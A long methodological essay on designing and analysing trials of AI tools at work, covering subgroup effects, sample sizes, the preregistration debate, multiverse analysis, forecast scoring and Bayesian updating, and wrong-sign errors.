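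A different random division would give somewhat different answers, and researchers might settle, even unintentionally, on one that suits them. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many divisions and report the median estimate and the median p-value. They also combine the confidence intervals by taking medians or other quantiles of their upper and lower limits. In an earlier version of the paper, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) doubled the median p-value, so that a median of 0.02 became 0.04. With the doubling, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. If there is nothing to find, each division has a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 0.025. The median falls below 0.025 only when at least half of the divisions do. If that happened in more than 5% of trials, the average share of such divisions would exceed 2.5%.

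A team that plans to use this method in a trial of AI at work can register nearly all of it. The plan would specify the outcome, the characteristics, the algorithm and its settings, the number of divisions and the number of groups. Every characteristic must come from before the trial. This rules out using how often people consulted the AI to separate gainers from losers, because that measure exists only for those who had the tool and may result from how well it was working for them.

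### Why opposite effects are harder to show than unequal ones

A positive β₂ shows that some people gain more than others, but it doesn't show that anyone loses. To check whether some groups gain while others lose, researchers can use a test that the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published in 1985. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) describes the calculation. For each group, researchers divide the estimated effect by its standard error and square the result. They then add up the squares separately for groups with estimated gains and groups with estimated losses. The test statistic, Q, is the smaller of the two totals, so it is large only if there is strong evidence that at least one group gains and at least one loses.

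With two groups, Q must exceed 2.71 (1.645²), which means that one group must show a gain and the other a loss, each significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. One-sided tests are enough because a false alarm is most likely when one group has a very large gain and the other has no effect. The first group is then certain to show a significant gain, and the second shows a significant loss by chance 5% of the time.

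The same reasoning gives the p-value for any number of groups, q. In the worst case, one group has an enormous gain and the other q − 1 have no effect, so each of those has an even chance of an estimate below zero. If h of them fall below zero, their squares add up to a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom, written χ²ₕ. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics package, describes a p-value built from these two parts:

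p = Σ (from h = 1 to q − 1) of [Binomial(h; q − 1, ½) × P(χ²ₕ > Q)]

Boos and colleagues give figures from a medical trial with four groups of patients. Measured as log relative hazards, which compare how quickly patients relapse or die, the effects were 0.531, −0.266, −0.030 and −0.724, with standard errors of about 0.2. The squared ratios of effect to standard error total 6.5 for the positive effect and 14.4 for the negative ones. Q is the smaller total, 6.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. When the effects were measured as the share of patients free of disease after three years, they had the same signs, but Q was only 4.3 and the p-value about 0.09. A team studying AI would have a similar choice between measuring time and speed, and should register one of them.

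The Gail–Simon test often fails to detect real crossing. In one simulation by Boos and colleagues, 200 people in five groups gained 0.5 SD on average, but some groups gained and others lost. The ordinary test for unequal effects detected the differences 77% of the time, while the Gail–Simon test detected the crossing 4% of the time. In another case, with large effects in both directions, the Gail–Simon test detected it 76% of the time. Boos and colleagues worry that researchers will find unequal effects, fail to find crossing, and wrongly conclude that the differences are unimportant.

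One proposal is to divide the standard deviation of the groups' effects by the average effect. If the two are equal and the effects follow a bell curve, about 16% of groups will have effects in the opposite direction to the average. But the ratio is hard to estimate when the average is near zero, as it is when gains and losses cancel out.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that novices and experts each make up half of a trial, that chance assigns half of each group to AI, and that AI raises novices' scores by 0.2 SD and lowers experts' scores by 0.2 SD. With N people in total, the standard error of each group's effect is √(8/N), and the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(16/N). For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The difference is 0.4 SD, so

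N = 16 × (2.8 / 0.4)² = 784.

To detect each group's own effect with 80% power, the trial needs

N = 8 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 1,568,

or about 1,570 people. The difference is easier to detect because it is twice as large as either effect while its standard error is only about 1.4 times as large. With 784 people, the team would have an 80% chance of showing that AI affects novices and experts differently, but only a 40% chance of showing, with the Gail–Simon test, that it affects them in opposite directions.

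Symmetrical effects are the easiest case. The table keeps the difference between the groups at 0.4 SD and makes the loss smaller.

| Effect on novices / experts (SD) | People needed to show that the effects differ | People needed to show that they are opposite (Gail–Simon test) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 / −0.20 | 784 | about 1,680 |
| +0.30 / −0.10 | 784 | about 4,950 |
| +0.35 / −0.05 | 784 | about 19,800 |

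These figures apply only if the researchers knew the groups in advance. If they use half the sample to find the groups, they need at least twice as many people, even if the search finds the right groups. The +0.20/−0.20 case would then take about 1,570 people to show a difference and 3,360 to show opposite effects. Chernozhukov and colleagues accept that a search reduces statistical power, and they advise researchers to register any dimension they already consider important.

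The trial with patent lawyers was capped at 350 people, which is enough to detect a difference in effect of about 0.6 SD between two equal-sized groups named in advance, such as a gain of 0.3 SD for juniors and a loss of 0.3 SD for seniors. If the researchers used half of the sample to search for groups, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would rise to about 0.85 SD. The 2025 study of open-source programmers had only 16 participants, far too few to compare types of programmer. But it randomized whether AI could be used on each job, so its data are better suited to finding which kinds of job AI speeds up or slows down.

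Testing participants before the trial can reduce these numbers. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with scores at the end, adjusting for them removes about half of the variance (0.7² is 0.49). The trial would then need about 400 people instead of 784, and 800 instead of 1,570. Baseline scores are also among the characteristics most likely to separate people who gain from people who lose. Even so, for most trials inside a single firm, the realistic choice is to name one or two groups in advance and treat any wider search as a source of ideas for the next trial. Searching for groups and confirming the findings in the same trial takes thousands of participants, which short online experiments or a very large employer might provide.

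### Groups that nobody registered

Sometimes researchers notice a pattern that neither their hypotheses nor their search procedure covered. Sarfati and Vilfort propose an adjustment for such results that works for both p-values and confidence intervals. It relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the estimates are approximately normally distributed, with variances and correlations that the researchers can estimate well, which is reasonable in large samples. The second, more demanding assumption is that the researchers can accurately state which results would have led them to report the unplanned estimate. Sarfati and Vilfort call these results the deviation set.

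An ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if the estimate were drawn from a complete bell curve. But if the researchers would have reported the estimate only under certain conditions, reported estimates come from only part of that curve. The method uses only that part to find the range of true effects for which the observed estimate would not be surprising.

Suppose a team finds a difference of 0.44 SD between novices' and experts' gains, with a standard error of 0.2, and reports it only because it was significant at the 5% level. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.83. Correcting for that selection gives an interval from about −0.12 to 0.75, so the team can no longer tell which group gained more. If the estimate had been 0.80 SD, the correction would have moved the lower limit only from 0.41 to 0.33.

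Sarfati and Vilfort apply the method to the experiment on sleep among the urban poor. Its researchers had registered separate estimates for naps alone and for naps combined with each of two programmes to improve sleep at night. After seeing the results, they pooled the three. The uncorrected interval for the pooled effect on an index of work, well-being and cognition ran from 0.031 to 0.182. One stated reason for pooling was that naps had similar effects with and without the night-time programmes, and correcting the interval for pooling on that basis changed nothing. Another was that neither programme had a significant effect by itself. Correcting for that reason as well moved the lower limit very close to zero. If the researchers had required p-values above 0.10 to call an effect insignificant, the lower limit would have fallen to −0.041.

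Even a reason for deviating from the registration that comes from the data requires no correction if it is statistically independent of the estimate. Suppose a team registered only the average effect, found it undetermined, and would have compared novices with experts whenever that happened. If the two groups are equal in size and equally variable, the difference between their effects is independent of the average, so the team can report the ordinary interval for that difference. Each group's own effect has a correlation of about 0.7 with the average, so the team would have to correct the intervals for those effects. If the team had compared people on 20 characteristics and reported the one with the largest difference, the deviation set would have to include the fact that this difference was the largest of the 20.

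The validity of the intervals depends on the stated deviation set. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that no useful procedure can guarantee valid intervals if researchers are free to misstate it. A determined sceptic can also propose another deviation set that would overturn an honest result. Sarfati and Vilfort recommend showing how the interval changes under a range of plausible cut-offs. Registering the search in advance avoids much of this argument, because nobody has to reconstruct what the researchers would have done with different data.

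### Whether the groups mean anything

An algorithm may produce a group that nobody can interpret, such as lawyers with four to nine years' experience who work on chemical patents and rarely used AI before. Describing the group's average member helps, but it doesn't explain why the group lost. If the losers are both more experienced and more likely to work on difficult cases, either characteristic could be responsible, or a third that nobody measured, because the trial randomized only access to AI. A manager deciding who should get the tool may not need to know the cause. A researcher who wants to know it would need another experiment, such as one that randomly assigns easy and difficult cases to experienced lawyers.

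The search also depends on what the researchers measured. If gainers and losers look alike on every recorded characteristic, no algorithm can separate them, and researchers can at most calculate bounds on the share of people harmed.

It is harder to know whether the same groups would appear elsewhere or later. Testing the groups on the second half of the data guards against chance patterns in the first, but both halves come from the same firm, months and version of the AI. A dividing line at four years' experience might reflect how that firm trains its staff, or a weakness in the AI that the vendor fixes in the next release.

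Researchers can test for this by keeping the prediction rule from the first trial and registering it for a second. They would use the old rule to calculate S for each new participant, then estimate β₂ again. Because the second trial needs no search, all of its participants can contribute to the test. A β₂ near 1 would mean that the pattern had carried over at full strength, and one near 0 that it had not carried over. A negative β₂ would mean that the people the rule predicted would gain most now tended to gain least. If the AI had changed between trials, a failure could mean either that the original groups were specific to the first trial's setting or that the new model affects people differently. To find out which, the researchers would have to include the old model in the second trial too.

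## The case for open exploration without registered hypotheses

A team that registers a search for gainers and losers must still choose its outcomes and characteristics before the trial. When a technology is new, researchers may not know what to measure. A firm that gives its engineers an AI assistant might plan to measure how fast they finish tasks, then discover that they have stopped asking one another for help, an outcome it could not have registered because nobody had thought of it.

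Supporters of open exploration want early studies to record as much as possible, follow whatever looks interesting, label the results as exploratory and publish all of them. Later trials could then test hypotheses that have some evidence behind them. Researchers have already used this kind of exploration to sort people's use of AI into six patterns. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) describes how psychologists reformed their hypothesis tests and then began to realize that they might not be ready to test hypotheses at all.

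Researchers in language technology may also not know in advance what to look for. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a debate between two invented philosophers. One cites a study which found that a language model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures. He asks how the researchers could have predicted this, or even known which features of languages to compare. The other replies that exploratory work need not be registered. But if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors may steer students away from exploration, which is the work a young field needs most.

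Much research is already exploratory. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in biostatistics and concluded that most such studies are essentially exploratory, including some that look confirmatory.

### What a registered guess adds

Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that registration does not make statistical tests more informative, because a test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory behind it. They also see little reason to expect that registration will lead researchers to better theories.

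Suppose a team believes that AI erodes skill because people practise less. It registers the prediction that AI users will score lower on an unaided test, and they do. Registration rules out that the team chose this test after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show that lost practice caused the lower scores. AI users might have tried less hard without their usual tool.

Researchers may abandon the direction they registered when the results contradict it. Gelman's blog post *The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) discusses a preregistered study of how everyday exposure to inequality affects people's willingness to publicly support redistribution. The result was the opposite of the prediction, though consistent with noise, and the researchers promptly proposed the opposite theory. The example supports Szollosi and colleagues' claim that registering a weak hypothesis does little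 for the theory. However, readers could see the reversal only because the original prediction was on record.

Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, also deny that an explanation is worse because someone thought of it after seeing the data. Researchers can still test its other implications. For example, a team might find that senior lawyers lost skill and attribute the loss to delegation. If that explanation is right, seniors who delegated little should have lost little skill. Usage logs that the team has collected but not yet examined could show that the explanation is wrong.

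The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo agrees, in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), that researchers can sometimes test a hypothesis properly with the same data that suggested it. Her example is searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal. The suspect comes from the data, but the match is strong evidence because false matches are extremely rare. If each innocent person had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search of a million people would produce a false match about 0.1% of the time. False alarms are far more common when a team searches 20 subgroups at the 5% level. Exploration in small trials of AI is usually much closer to the subgroup search than to the DNA search.

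BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, asks how strong a theory would have to be to determine how researchers construct an outcome, handle missing data and treat outliers. Few theories of AI at work are nearly that strong. BETA also suggests that the case for registration may be stronger for policy evaluations than for tests of scientific theories. An employer who wants to know whether a tool lowers workers' unaided skill has a question like a policy evaluator's, and needs a trustworthy estimate even if nobody can explain the result.

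### How a single analysis can mislead

Researchers who explore their data may feel safer than they should if they ran only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Researchers often choose a reasonable test after looking at the data, but would have chosen another reasonable test if the data had looked different. Critics who raise this problem seem to be accusing them of running many tests and hiding most of them. The researchers truthfully deny that, but their choice of test still depended on the data.

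Suppose that AI has no effect on the unaided skill of novices or experts. A team compares the averages, sees that the gap between AI users and others is larger among experts, and tests only that gap. If the gap had been larger among novices, the team would have tested that one instead. When the two groups are the same size and equally variable, the larger gap is significant whenever either gap is. With a 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the team had run both tests and reported the more significant one.

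Researchers rarely feel that they are searching for a result when they choose a test, because a broad hypothesis can justify many specific tests. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans each do better on a maths problem about health care or on the same problem about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researchers can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, they can say that women are more sensitive to context.

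Listing every analysis that the team ran would not solve this, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run on different data (Gelman, 2016, *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*). Researchers sometimes complain that critics are guessing what those analyses would have been. In *Preregistration like random sampling* (2017), Gelman answers that anyone who reports a p-value is already making a strong assumption about what they would have done with different data.

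Exploration can still be useful despite these problems. Gelman and Loken say that they have often thought of interactions only after looking at their own data, and that forking paths would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. For example, an estimate five standard errors from zero has a p-value of about 0.0000006, which rises to only about 0.00002 after a Bonferroni correction for 36 possible analyses.

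### Thirty-six analyses of one trial

A modest trial offers that many analyses. Suppose a team has three outcomes, four defensible ways of choosing the sample and three sets of control variables. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 analyses. If AI affects nothing and the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

Real analyses are not independent, because they reuse the same people. A sample without recent recruits may still contain 90% of the original lawyers. Controlling for experience may hardly change the estimate. Even different outcomes may be correlated, since lawyers who write clearly may also write accurately. When one analysis produces a false positive, similar analyses tend to produce one too, so the false positives cluster in fewer trials.

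If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 55%. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 18%, still more than three times the intended 5%. It would fall to 5% only if all 36 analyses were effectively the same. For estimates that jointly follow a bell curve, correlation can never raise the chance above 84%.

### Whether exploratory p-values keep their meaning

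Rubin (2017) argues in *Do p Values Lose Their Meaning in Exploratory Analyses?* that p-values keep their meaning in exploratory work. Many supporters of registration disagree, on the grounds that nobody knows how many tests to correct for, but Rubin counts errors separately for each hypothesis. If researchers test whether men are more prejudiced than women on five measures, and will count a difference on any of them as support, they have five chances to be wrong about one hypothesis and should correct for five tests. If they also test whether men have higher self-esteem, that is a separate hypothesis with its own 5% risk of error.

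Rubin compares testing many hypotheses to buying 100 lottery tickets, which raises the chance of winning something but not the chance that any particular ticket wins. He also considers it arbitrary to correct for all the hypotheses in one article rather than those in a single analysis or a researcher's whole career.

The argument works when researchers would have reported the claim whatever the result. If an employer asked only about unaided accuracy, that result doesn't need to pass a stricter test just because the team also measured job satisfaction. The argument fails when the result determines whether researchers report the claim, because readers who see only the selected results will badly misjudge the evidence.

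Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, discusses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colors of jelly bean for a link with acne. He holds that a claim about green jelly beans alone, with a p-value of 0.023, is valid even if the scientists conceal the other 19 tests. But if they mention green jelly beans only because the result was significant at the 5% level, the adjustment that Sarfati and Vilfort propose for selected results raises the p-value to 0.023/0.05, or 0.46. Frane also objects that corrections such as Bonferroni's allow researchers to make statements about each hypothesis, in addition to protecting a joint claim about all of them.

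Rubin suggests that researchers deal with forking paths by interpreting the p-value as if every repetition of the study would use the test they actually ran. This is coherent when the choice of test doesn't depend on the estimated effect. In the example of novices and experts, the team chose its test because the gap was large. Imagining that it would always have tested experts ignores the choice that made a false alarm likely.

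### What readers can check

In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues respond to the worry about weak hypotheses by arguing that researchers without a hypothesis can still register the analyses they plan to run. A team could therefore register its 36 analyses without a prediction, and readers could correct for the number of tests. This answers much of the case against registering guesses, but it doesn't help with effects that no planned analysis covers, such as the engineers no longer asking one another for help.

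Lakens (2019) argues in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* that researchers preregister their plans so that others can judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. Researchers with perfect memories, Lakens argues, could prevent bias without registering, by making a mental note of their plans. Lakens accepts that registration doesn't by itself make a test more severe, and that it may add nothing when only one analysis is possible.

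In one of Lakens's examples, researchers register a test for a straight-line relationship, find nothing and then report a curve. A reviewer who has seen similar curves in other data finds this convincing. The reviewer then obtains the dataset and finds eight versions of the outcome, only one of which yields a significant curve. The researchers had not registered which version they would use, and they had broken their registered rule for when to stop collecting data.

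Rubin argues that registration adds nothing if researchers publish their data, materials and code, explain their choices and show how the results change under other reasonable analyses. In the example, open data was enough to reveal the eight versions, but the reviewer needed the registered plan to learn that the researchers had stopped early. In trials of AI inside firms, outsiders often can't get the data, so a dated plan may be the only thing they can check.

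Rubin (2024) responds that registration doesn't help readers judge how severe a test was when researchers may deviate from the plan, because nobody knows how much the freedom to deviate weakened the test. This criticism is fair when researchers changed the main analysis after seeing the results, but weaker if they report both analyses, as Nosek and colleagues advise. Maziarz points out in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that registration also leaves the rewards for striking results in place. Studies of published results differ on how much registration reduces selective reporting.

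Preregistration may have another use, even in exploratory studies. In *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p hacking* (2025), Gelman uses the term mainly to mean simulating data before a study. This helps him form expectations and notice when the real data are surprising. A team could simulate data for an AI trial in the same way without committing to a hypothesis.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

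Instead of choosing one of the 36 analyses, a team can run and report them all. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. A specification curve displays the results in order. For a trial of how AI use affects lawyers' unaided drafting, the procedure has five steps:

1. The team lists each decision that reasonable researchers might make differently, and the options for each. The outcomes are accuracy, clarity and speed. The samples are all lawyers, those with no earlier AI use, those who joined before the current year, and those without extreme scores on a test before the trial. The controls are none, the earlier test score, or that score plus years of experience.
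2. It combines the options and removes any combinations that make no sense. Here all 36 remain.
3. It runs every analysis and records each estimate with its confidence interval. This full set of results is the multiverse.
4. To draw the specification curve, it plots the estimates in order from the largest loss to the largest gain. A grid underneath marks the outcome, sample and controls behind each estimate.
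5. It shuffles the labels that record who had AI, following the original method of randomization, and runs all the analyses again. After 1,000 shuffles, it checks how often chance alone produced a result as extreme as the real one, such as a median estimate at least as far from zero.

The last step accounts for the overlap between analyses. Each shuffled dataset contains the same people with the same scores, so the analyses remain correlated as they were in the real data. If 20 of the 1,000 shuffles give a median at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is about 0.02. The team should choose the median, or another summary, before looking at the curve.

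### When the estimates fall on both sides of zero

Suppose the curve for this trial contains 17 losses and 19 gains, each with a standard error of about 0.1 SD. It would be a mistake to treat these as votes and call the result a narrow win for AI. A team could change the count by adding another way of measuring clarity. The grid shows that the median estimate is close to zero because losses on accuracy offset gains on clarity:

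| Outcome (12 analyses each) | Losses / gains | Range of estimates (SD) | Analyses whose 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12 / 0 | −0.31 to −0.19 | 11 |
| Clarity | 0 / 12 | +0.12 to +0.28 | 5 |
| Speed | 5 / 7 | −0.06 to +0.07 | 0 |

Here the direction of the effect depends on the outcome, so the team should shuffle the labels and test the median for each outcome separately, correcting for three tests. It might conclude that accuracy fell, clarity probably rose, and the direction for speed is undetermined.

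If the sign of the accuracy estimates changed with the sample, the effect might differ between kinds of lawyer, or the smaller samples might just be noisier. The team would need to test the difference in effect directly. In a randomized trial, controls measured beforehand should usually change the estimate little. If they reverse its sign, the effect is probably very small or the groups differed by chance at the start. If positive and negative estimates are scattered across the grid and all the intervals include zero, the trial hasn't determined a direction.

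Some analyses don't belong on the curve. For example, comparing only the lawyers who chose to use AI every day with the whole comparison group loses the benefit of randomization. Including that comparison beside 36 sound analyses would make the result look more uncertain than it is, and a team that disliked the result could add several more like it. A multiverse shows how much the conclusion depends on the listed choices, but researchers still have to justify which choices they list.

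### When analysis becomes cheap

Running dozens of analyses used to take an analyst considerable time, but AI has changed this. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied an automated AI workflow to 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that researchers publish with their articles) from five leading economics journals. The AI tried to reproduce the original calculations and checked how sensitive they were. It found discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

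One check removes small amounts of data to see whether an estimate changes. The economists who proposed it demonstrated it on nine articles. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, about half, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%, so the estimate either changed sign or more than doubled.

That half of the articles may still have reached the right conclusions, because an article may report many estimates and only one had to change this much. Estimates near zero also change easily in percentage terms. If removing one lawyer moves an estimate from 0.02 to −0.01 SD, the estimate has changed by 150%, but both figures indicate a very small effect. A reversal from 0.3 to −0.1 SD would be much more serious. For AI trials with estimates close to zero, the check is a useful warning against building a theory on the sign of the estimate.

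With tools like these, a team can report every reasonable analysis with little effort, and a reader with the data can add any that the team left out. But a team can also use them to run all 36 analyses and choose which one to publish. The tools can also suggest new analyses. For 923 articles, Schwartz and colleagues obtained extensions that fitted the original aims and assumptions. A researcher could generate many such extensions for a single trial and publish only the significant ones, with a plausible reason for each.

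Automated analysis can leave a complete log, which would let readers count the tests that were run. But the log is weak protection if researchers can explore in one session and publish the log of another. The log would be more convincing if an outside archive held the data and recorded every analysis from the first time anyone opened the data. This could also work for companies that refuse to release their data, since the archive could publish the log and results without publishing anyone's records.

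## The case for registering forecasts instead of hypotheses

A researcher may not know whether AI will raise or lower workers' unaided skill but still think a gain is three times as likely as a loss. She can register that belief as a 75% chance of a gain. The forecast replaces only the directional hypothesis, so her plan must still specify the outcome she will measure and the test she will use.

Without a forecast, readers can't easily tell how much they have learned from a study, since a gain and a loss can both look obvious afterwards. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) propose that researchers routinely collect predictions before anyone knows the results. Researchers could then compare a result with the average expert prediction instead of with zero. If experts expected a large gain and the trial shows no effect, the null result is informative,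 and journals might be more willing to publish it. Over time, researchers would also learn whose predictions to trust and could use them to choose which treatments to test.

### Collecting forecasts

The three economists developed the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post surveys about their planned studies. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, each survey takes 5 to 15 minutes. Most forecasters are academics, but some researchers also want predictions from policymakers, practitioners or the public. Researchers can look at the forecasts before running the study, to see where people are most uncertain, or wait until they have the results.

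In April 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann used the platform in *AI sycophancy and decision-making* to ask whether AI use polarizes or depolarizes people's decisions. They offered a lottery-based payment for forecasts that fell within set bounds. Such a payment encourages people to name the most likely effect size, but it doesn't reward them for stating an honest probability of a gain, which needs a different scoring rule.

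The wording and layout of a survey can affect the answers. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three field experiments in developing countries. Forecasters read a short description that the research team had approved, saw the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the outcome in a reference group, and then predicted the effect. Whether they answered in SD or in everyday units made no difference. But forecasters predicted 0.21 SD on average with a slider that ran from −1 to +1 SD, and only 0.12 SD with one that ran from −0.5 to +0.5. Only one person with the narrow slider chose its upper limit, so the limit itself did not cause the lower predictions. People may have taken the range as a hint about plausible effects.

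For a trial of AI at work, a team could ask each forecaster for the probability of a gain, a best guess of its size, and a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. It should ask separately about output with AI and skill without it. Participants can forecast too, preferably before they learn which group they are in.

### From forecast to result

Suppose a researcher's forecast of AI's effect on unaided skill is a bell curve centred on +0.2 SD, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.2. About 84% of the curve lies above zero, so she puts the chance of a gain at 84%. A trial with about 400 people would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 0.1 SD. Her forecast for that estimate has to include this error, so its spread is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, and the chance of a positive estimate is about 81%.

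The Social Science Prediction Platform (2025) scores numerical forecasts by their average distance from the results, in SD. This measure takes no special account of direction. A forecast of +0.05 for a result of −0.05 scores better than a forecast of +0.4 for a result of +0.2, although the first has the wrong sign. To score a probability p of a positive estimate, researchers can use the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² if the estimate is positive and p² if it is negative. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes that the chance is q expects a score of

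q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

Suppose the trial estimates an effect of −0.1 SD. The researcher's 81% gets a poor Brier score of 0.66. Her forecast put the chance of a result at least this low at about 9%, which makes it surprising but not astonishing. If she had been more confident, with a spread of 0.1 around the same best guess, the chance would have been under 2%.

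She can also work out what to believe now. Statisticians call her belief before the data the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the estimate, weighting each by one over its squared spread. The prior gets a weight of 1/0.2², or 25, and the estimate gets 1/0.1², or 100:

updated mean = (25 × 0.2 + 100 × (−0.1)) / 125 = −0.04

The updated spread is √(1/125), or about 0.09, and the chance of a positive effect falls from 84% to about 33%. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.32 and left the direction undetermined, but the researcher has gone from expecting a gain to leaning towards a loss, and she can quantify the change.

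Other people would start from different priors. For example, a sceptic who thinks AI has little effect either way might centre the prior on zero with a spread of 0.1.

| Prior mean and spread (SD) | Chance of a gain beforehand | After an estimate of −0.1 from 400 people | After the same estimate from 1,600 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful: +0.2, 0.2 | 84% | 33% | 4% |
| Sceptical: 0, 0.1 | 50% | 24% | 4% |
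| Confident of a gain: +0.2, 0.1 | 98% | 76% | 19% |
| Gloomy: −0.2, 0.2 | 16% | 9% | 1% |

A stricter sceptic, with a spread of 0.05 around zero, would end at 33% after the smaller trial, the same figure as the hopeful researcher. Their beliefs would still differ, because the strict sceptic would expect a loss of only 0.02 SD.

### Scoring predictions from pilot data

When a team has run a pilot, it can register a model's predictions instead of someone's opinion. Smith, Zheng and Gelman (2022), in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, criticize the usual practice of predicting a significant coefficient and then marking the prediction right or wrong. They measure on a continuous scale how far the new data depart from the pilot:

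1. The team divides the pilot data into several parts and fits a predictive model repeatedly, leaving out a different part each time.
2. It calculates how badly each model predicts the part left out. The average is the cross-validation error, CV.
3. After the main trial, it uses the same models to predict the new data. The average is the validation error, Val.
4. In the simplest version, the prediction score is Val − CV.

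Written out,

Val − CV = (1/N′) Σ L(y′ᵢ, f(x′ᵢ)) − (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where y is a person's outcome, x is what the team knew about that person (including whether they had AI), f is a model fitted without the part of the pilot that contains the person, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. N is the number of people, and the primes mark the main trial, where the team shares the fitted models out among the participants. A poor model predicts badly everywhere, so subtracting CV leaves only the extra error in the new data. If the squared error averages 0.70 in the pilot and 0.95 in the trial, the score is 0.25.

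Smith and colleagues apply the method to a game in which players choose whether to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters had registered the prediction that players would cooperate most when their social networks changed rapidly, and an ordinary test confirmed it (p = 0.0001). The prediction scores likewise indicated that the experiment was broadly similar to the pilot, but they also showed that the new players behaved more predictably than those in the pilot, a difference the test did not detect.

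The score depends on the chosen model and can reflect only the kinds of difference that model can represent. The score also measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so a trial in which people gained far more than in the pilot could have the same score as one in which they lost. When the direction of the effect is in doubt, the team should also register the probability of a gain.

### Significant results with the wrong sign

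A forecast of an effect's size also helps readers judge how far to trust the sign of a significant result. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) assume a true effect and calculate how often repeats of the same study would give a significant result, how often those significant results would have the wrong sign (a Type S error), and how much they would exaggerate the effect on average.

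If the true gain is half a standard error, such as 0.05 SD in a trial with a standard error of 0.1, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error will exceed 1.96 in 7.2% of studies and fall below −1.96 in 0.7%. About 7.9% of studies will therefore reach significance, and roughly 9% of those will report a loss. Every significant estimate will also exaggerate the size of the effect, because in this example it must be at least 0.196 SD in either direction, almost four times the true gain.

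| True effect, in standard errors | Studies that reach significance | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 39% | 23 times |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | about 0.0001% | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin developed the idea in response to a study of 2,972 people that found the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The p-value was 0.015. Earlier research on births suggested that any true difference would be well under one point, and the study's standard error was 3.3 points. If the true difference were 0.3 points, about 40% of statistically significant results from such a study would have the wrong sign, and on average significant results would overstate the size of the difference 25-fold.

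These calculations need a plausible effect size from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin warn against taking it from the study's own estimate or a small pilot, since both tend to be too large. Registered forecasts are one alternative, but if they are too optimistic, they will understate the risk of getting the sign wrong. In a trial with a standard error of 0.1 SD, a forecast of 0.28 SD makes a wrong sign look practically impossible, but if the true effect is 0.05 SD, 9% of statistically significant estimates will have the wrong sign.

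Some statisticians reject the measure. Lakens (2025) calls Type S errors "conceptually incoherent" and argues that their probabilities only reproduce existing error rates with the possibility of a zero effect removed. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. Such a test is a better basis for a decision about a tool, but the wrong-sign rate is still a useful warning about small trials. Gelman (2016) doesn't usually calculate this rate in his own research, because he prefers not to summarize results by statistical significance.

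### Whether the choice of prior is arbitrary

In the example of 400 people, the final chance of a gain ranged from 9% to 76% depending on the prior. A company that sells an AI tool could choose the prior that suits it, and registration would only prevent it from doing so after seeing the data.

Teams can reduce this freedom by taking the prior from outside forecasters. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt estimate that 15 to 30 of them are enough to establish the average forecast for similar projects. Some arbitrariness would remain. With a spread of 0.2, moving the prior mean from 0.12 to 0.21 SD, the difference between their two sliders, would raise the final chance of a gain from 27% to 34%. A bigger trial helps more than a better survey. With 1,600 people, everyone in the example except the person confident of a gain ends up putting the chance at 4% or less. A team should report the result under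 several registered priors. If the sign depends on the prior, readers can see that the trial was too small to settle it.

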